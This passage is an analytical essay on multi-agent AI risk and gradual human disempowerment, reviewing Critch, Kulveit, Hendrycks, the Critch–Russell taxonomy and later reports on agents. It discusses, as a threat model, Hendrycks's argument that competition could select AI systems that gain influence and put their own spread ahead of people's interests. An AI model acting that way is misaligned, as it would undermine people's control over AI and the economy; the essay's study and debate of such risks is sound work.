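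Oil states are a partial precedent, since a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work. Several such governments are dictatorships. Norway is an encouraging exception. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. That suggests people should secure their political rights before automation reduces their bargaining power. But even oil states need people to serve as police and soldiers, and those people can refuse orders. A government with automated security forces would not face that limit.

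When the paper appeared, critics objected, much as Shulman had to Critch in 2021, that aligned AI advisers would warn people in time. People would then lose control only if the systems were misaligned or a small group seized power, both familiar risks.

Kulveit replied that optimists tend to move the problem from one area to another. When they are asked how people without jobs would keep their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When they are asked why the state would do so, they appeal to voters or culture, which AI would also be changing. This is a good reply to anyone who considers one institution at a time, but it is less effective against Shulman's version, in which aligned advisers help people in all of these areas at once.

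The critics' argument is strongest if people get such advisers early, while they still have the power to act on advice. An honest warning is little use to someone with no vote, no savings and nothing to withhold. Neither side has shown whether good advice will arrive before people lose that power, and this matters more to the dispute than whether advice would help in principle.

### How could anyone reduce the pressure to compete?

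Zwetsloot and Dafoe had looked to shared norms, and Critch to better mechanisms for interaction between companies. AI Impacts lists destructive competition as a separate argument for existential risk from AI. The argument is that competition favours whatever behaviour survives well, even if every competitor dislikes the result, and that AI may intensify this competition.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on any population, biological or not, if its members vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how many copies they leave. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions, because developers build many different models, reuse the designs that work, and stop using those that don't. Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces would favour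 systems that gain influence and put their own spread ahead of people's interests.

The last step of Hendrycks's argument is weak. Selection favours whatever helps a system spread, and for now that largely means pleasing customers. Farmers have selected animals for thousands of years and produced tame cattle. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if the people choosing between systems can't tell which ones are safe, or are under too much pressure to choose the safer ones. The first condition is Christiano's problem of measures that fail, and the second is Critch's problem of competition. Selection connects these problems but doesn't make either condition more likely.

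Hendrycks suggested designing systems with better motivations, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. These are sensible aims, but the third largely restates the question. In the same year, Critch and Russell published a taxonomy that sorts large-scale AI risks by who is accountable. Its first category, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from automated processes for which nobody in particular is mainly responsible, and it includes a version of the Production Web. The taxonomy makes it easier to see that such cases need their own remedies, but it contains little about what would reduce the pressure.

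Critch tried a different approach by moving into healthcare technology. His LessWrong profile describes him as chief executive of Encultured AI, and he explained the move in an October 2024 essay. He hoped to strengthen an industry whose business is keeping people healthy, so that it could counteract industries that might eventually operate without people. If this worked, some of the fastest-growing companies would have a commercial reason to protect human life. But a healthcare company has to compete for electricity, land and computing power with companies that have no such reason.

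### Did the critics influence later work?

Some later texts have clear connections to the critics, though a shared subject alone does not show influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* shares an author with ARCHES and cites Christiano's 2019 post. Clifton and Kulveit are co-authors of the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, as is Edward Hughes, who also co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Critch co-wrote the taxonomy with Russell. *Paths to failure* (2023), a classification of routes to uncontrollable AI, explicitly draws on Christiano, Clarke and Critch. Much of the later work therefore comes from the critics or from people who worked with them.

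The Australian report sorts agents by who governs them. This resembles the approach in ARCHES, but anyone who studied companies deploying agents might well arrive at the same division. Reid and colleagues say they are interested because organisations are already using agents.

Links from other posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum give a rough idea of how much attention Critch's March 2021 post received. Seventeen later posts from 2021 link to it, as do 26 from 2022, 25 from 2023, 10 from 2024, nine from 2025, and two from the first half of 2026. These figures exclude comments and count pieces that appeared on both forums once. Some of the posts are only reading lists or prize announcements. Still, attention to Critch's post had fallen well before the largest reports on its subject came out in 2025, so those reports do not seem to have grown out of continuing forum discussion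 of the post.

### Did the questions stay neglected?

In early 2021, Critch expected questions about many people and many AI systems to stay neglected for at least three to five years.

Critch seems to have been right about the first three years. The field had money, since the Cooperative AI Foundation began work in 2021 with a $15 million endowment. But by early 2024, two of the main contributions to the questions he cared about were Hendrycks's argument about selection and the taxonomy that Critch himself co-wrote. Neither offered a tested way to make a group of systems safe.

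The five-year forecast was less accurate. *Gradual Disempowerment* and the report by Hammond and his colleagues appeared within weeks of each other in early 2025. According to Reid and colleagues, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, backed by more than 30 countries, greatly expanded its discussion of agents and found that interactions between them create further risks. A subject covered in a report with that much backing is no longer obscure. Reid and colleagues' own government-funded report came out a few months after the five years ended.

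The methods are further behind. Reid and colleagues still list multi-agent evaluation and standards for identifying agents as gaps, although their proposed controls depend on both. A proper assessment would also compare how much effort goes into each kind of work. Shah guessed in 2020 that intent alignment was getting far more effort than multi/multi problems. If both have grown tenfold since then, there is far more multi/multi research, but the imbalance that Critch complained about has not changed.

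Critch expected companies to neglect these problems because solving them was nobody's job. That has proved only partly true. A company whose purchasing agent deals with strangers has a good commercial reason to stop it from being cheated, so some multi-agent safety work now has paying customers. It has much less reason to ask whether a million such agents leave people with any say in the economy. Reid and colleagues found that some risks are not the responsibility of any existing actor. They describe these gaps for policymakers but do not recommend who should fill them.
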